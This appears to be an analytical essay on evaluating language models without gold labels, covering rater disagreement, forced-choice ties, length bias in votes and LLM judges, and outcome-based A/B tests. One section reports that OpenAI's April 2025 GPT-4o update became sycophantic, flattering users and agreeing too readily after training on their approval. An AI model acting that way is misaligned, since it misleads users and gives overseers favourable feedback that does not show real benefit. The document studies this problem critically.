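Even careful raters may disagree about whether a longer answer is better. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating task indeterminate when more than one verdict can be correct, and gives disagreement over length as an example. The paper separates three reasons why labels differ: raters may interpret the task differently, the form may make them pick one option when they find two reasonable, or their attention may lapse, which is the only one of the three that is a mistake.

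In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, three annotators decided whether edits to scientific sentences made them claim more than the evidence supported. Their average agreement was at least 97% for changes of format, tone or word order, but 69% for padding and 40% for elaboration. Some of the padding had accidentally added claims, with phrases like "as is well known". After Chen and colleagues filtered those out, one annotator still thought the added explanations changed the claim in 32 of 46 cases, while the other two almost never thought so. The instructions didn't settle the question, so more annotators would only have shown how opinion was divided.

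Combining such labels into a single verdict can distort the win rate. Suppose that on every prompt, 60% of the people who might ask it are better off with B's long answer and 40% with A's short one. If many raters judged each pair and the majority decided, B would win every time, for a win rate of 100%. The win rate would be 60% with one randomly chosen rater per pair, which is θ if the raters resemble the users and correctly judge which answer is better for them.

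Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for every verdict they consider reasonable. In their test, five commercial language models judged whether online comments were toxic. The judge that the usual validation would have selected performed 34% worse than the one their method selected. This result for toxicity may not apply to preferences between answers. But Guerdan and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference, the basis of the developer's correction, relies on the same kind of human label as the usual validation and has the same weakness.

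### Forced choices and hidden ties

A rater who sees no difference between two answers, but has to choose one, may well choose the longer. Let π_B be the share of prompts on which raters really prefer B, π_T the share on which they see a tie, and a the share of ties that they give to B. The forced-choice win rate is

$$h = \pi_B + a\,\pi_T.$$

Zhang and colleagues proved that forced choices alone can't determine how many pairs are really ties. Suppose the developer's raters see a tie on 40% of prompts and choose B on 48% of all prompts.

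| How raters break ties | Really prefer B | Really prefer A | Win rate with each tie counted as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 28% | 32% | 48% |
| 60% of ties go to the longer answer, B | 24% | 36% | 44% |

In the second row, length decides only the pairs on which raters had no preference, but it still hides two-thirds of the loss. The developer can prevent this by offering a tie button. Discarding the undecided votes instead would leave B with 47% of the remaining votes in the first row and 40% in the second, making the difference between the models look larger than it is. Arena drops skipped votes from the comparisons it inserts into ordinary chats, so each vote it counts there is for one model or the other. Some people may skip for reasons other than a tie.

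### Votes, expert review, finished tasks and later behaviour

The developer could replace quick votes with a reference closer to user benefit, but each alternative has gaps of its own.

| Reference | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quick vote | Which answer someone liked on reading it | Errors the voter can't see, and anything that happens later |
| Expert review with time to check | Accuracy and completeness | What this user needed, and the time it takes to read |
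| Task completion | Whether the work got done, and how well | Effort, learning, and requests with no clear end |
| Later behaviour in a randomised product test | What users do next | Their reasons, and effects after the test ends |

A voter who wrote the prompt knows what it was for, but an expert doesn't, and may not mind a 500-word answer when paid to read it. Experts are more useful for finding out whether quick voters were misled. The developer could have the same raters judge a pair of answers at a glance and again after checking the facts. If their preference for B fell from 48% to 45%, 3 points of the original preference came from first impressions that changed after the fact-check.

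Task completion works best as a measure when the task has an objective test, such as whether code runs. For open-ended work, a person or a model has to judge the result. Morabito and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge, so any length bias it has could affect their measure.

User behaviour in a product is often hard to interpret, though it seems more objective than labels. A longer answer takes longer to read, so time spent in the app may rise even if users gain nothing. Users may ask fewer follow-up questions because the answer covered everything or because they gave up.

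Arena launched a leaderboard in June 2026 that ranks AI agents by signals such as file downloads, retries and expressions of disapproval. By mid-October it had redefined two of these signals. The first rewarded models for fixing a mistake after a user corrected them, but gave no credit for avoiding the mistake. The second measured how quickly a model recovered from a failed command, so it ignored sessions in which nothing failed. Its replacement uses an LLM judge to decide which commands failed.

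### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, shows how several favourable measurements can share a fault. OpenAI soon withdrew the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

In a follow-up account, OpenAI says that its offline evaluations "generally looked good" and that the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. According to the newsletter Interconnects, these tests tracked engagement time and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some of OpenAI's hands-on testers had doubts, and Willison thinks the company's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over those doubts.

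OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. It believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The training and the A/B tests both relied on users' immediate approval, so the good test results were weak evidence that users were better off. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

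An A/B test can correctly measure how an update affects users' approval and still be misleading about how much it benefits them. This is only one case, and the problem was flattery, not length. But if the developer's judge, raters and users' thumbs-up ratings all favour longer answers, she could make the same mistake, and good results on all three would be little more evidence of benefit than a good result on one.

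### Connecting votes to benefit

To learn whether users gain, the developer needs data on an outcome that she is willing to count as benefit. She could randomly give users A or B and record whether each one solved the problem they came with. If μ_A and μ_B are the shares who succeed, and prompts with the same outcome under both models count as half, then

$$\theta = 50\% + \frac{\mu_B-\mu_A}{2}.$$

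A fall in the success rate from 60% to 56% corresponds to a θ of 48%. A test that shows each user only one version needs about 2,400 users per version to detect this fall 80% of the time, and it doesn't need human labels or a judge. If the outcome is graded, such as minutes saved, the test gives the average gain but not θ, because it can't show on how many prompts the other version would have done better. The average may be more useful than θ, because it accounts for the size of each gain.

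A test like this is too slow to run for every new prompt, so the developer would like to use votes between tests. To do that, she has to compare how model changes affect votes with how they affect outcomes, because the surrogate paradox means that a correlation between the two among one model's answers isn't enough. Each model change gives her only one such comparison. A team that has run product tests on twenty past changes could check whether those that lengthened answers won more votes than their outcomes justified. A team without that history has to assume how much users gain from the extra words, as it would with an LLM judge.

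Outcome data also requires judgment, because someone has to choose which outcome to measure. If success means finishing today's homework, a long explanation that helps a student solve next week's problems on her own counts no more than a short answer that she copies.
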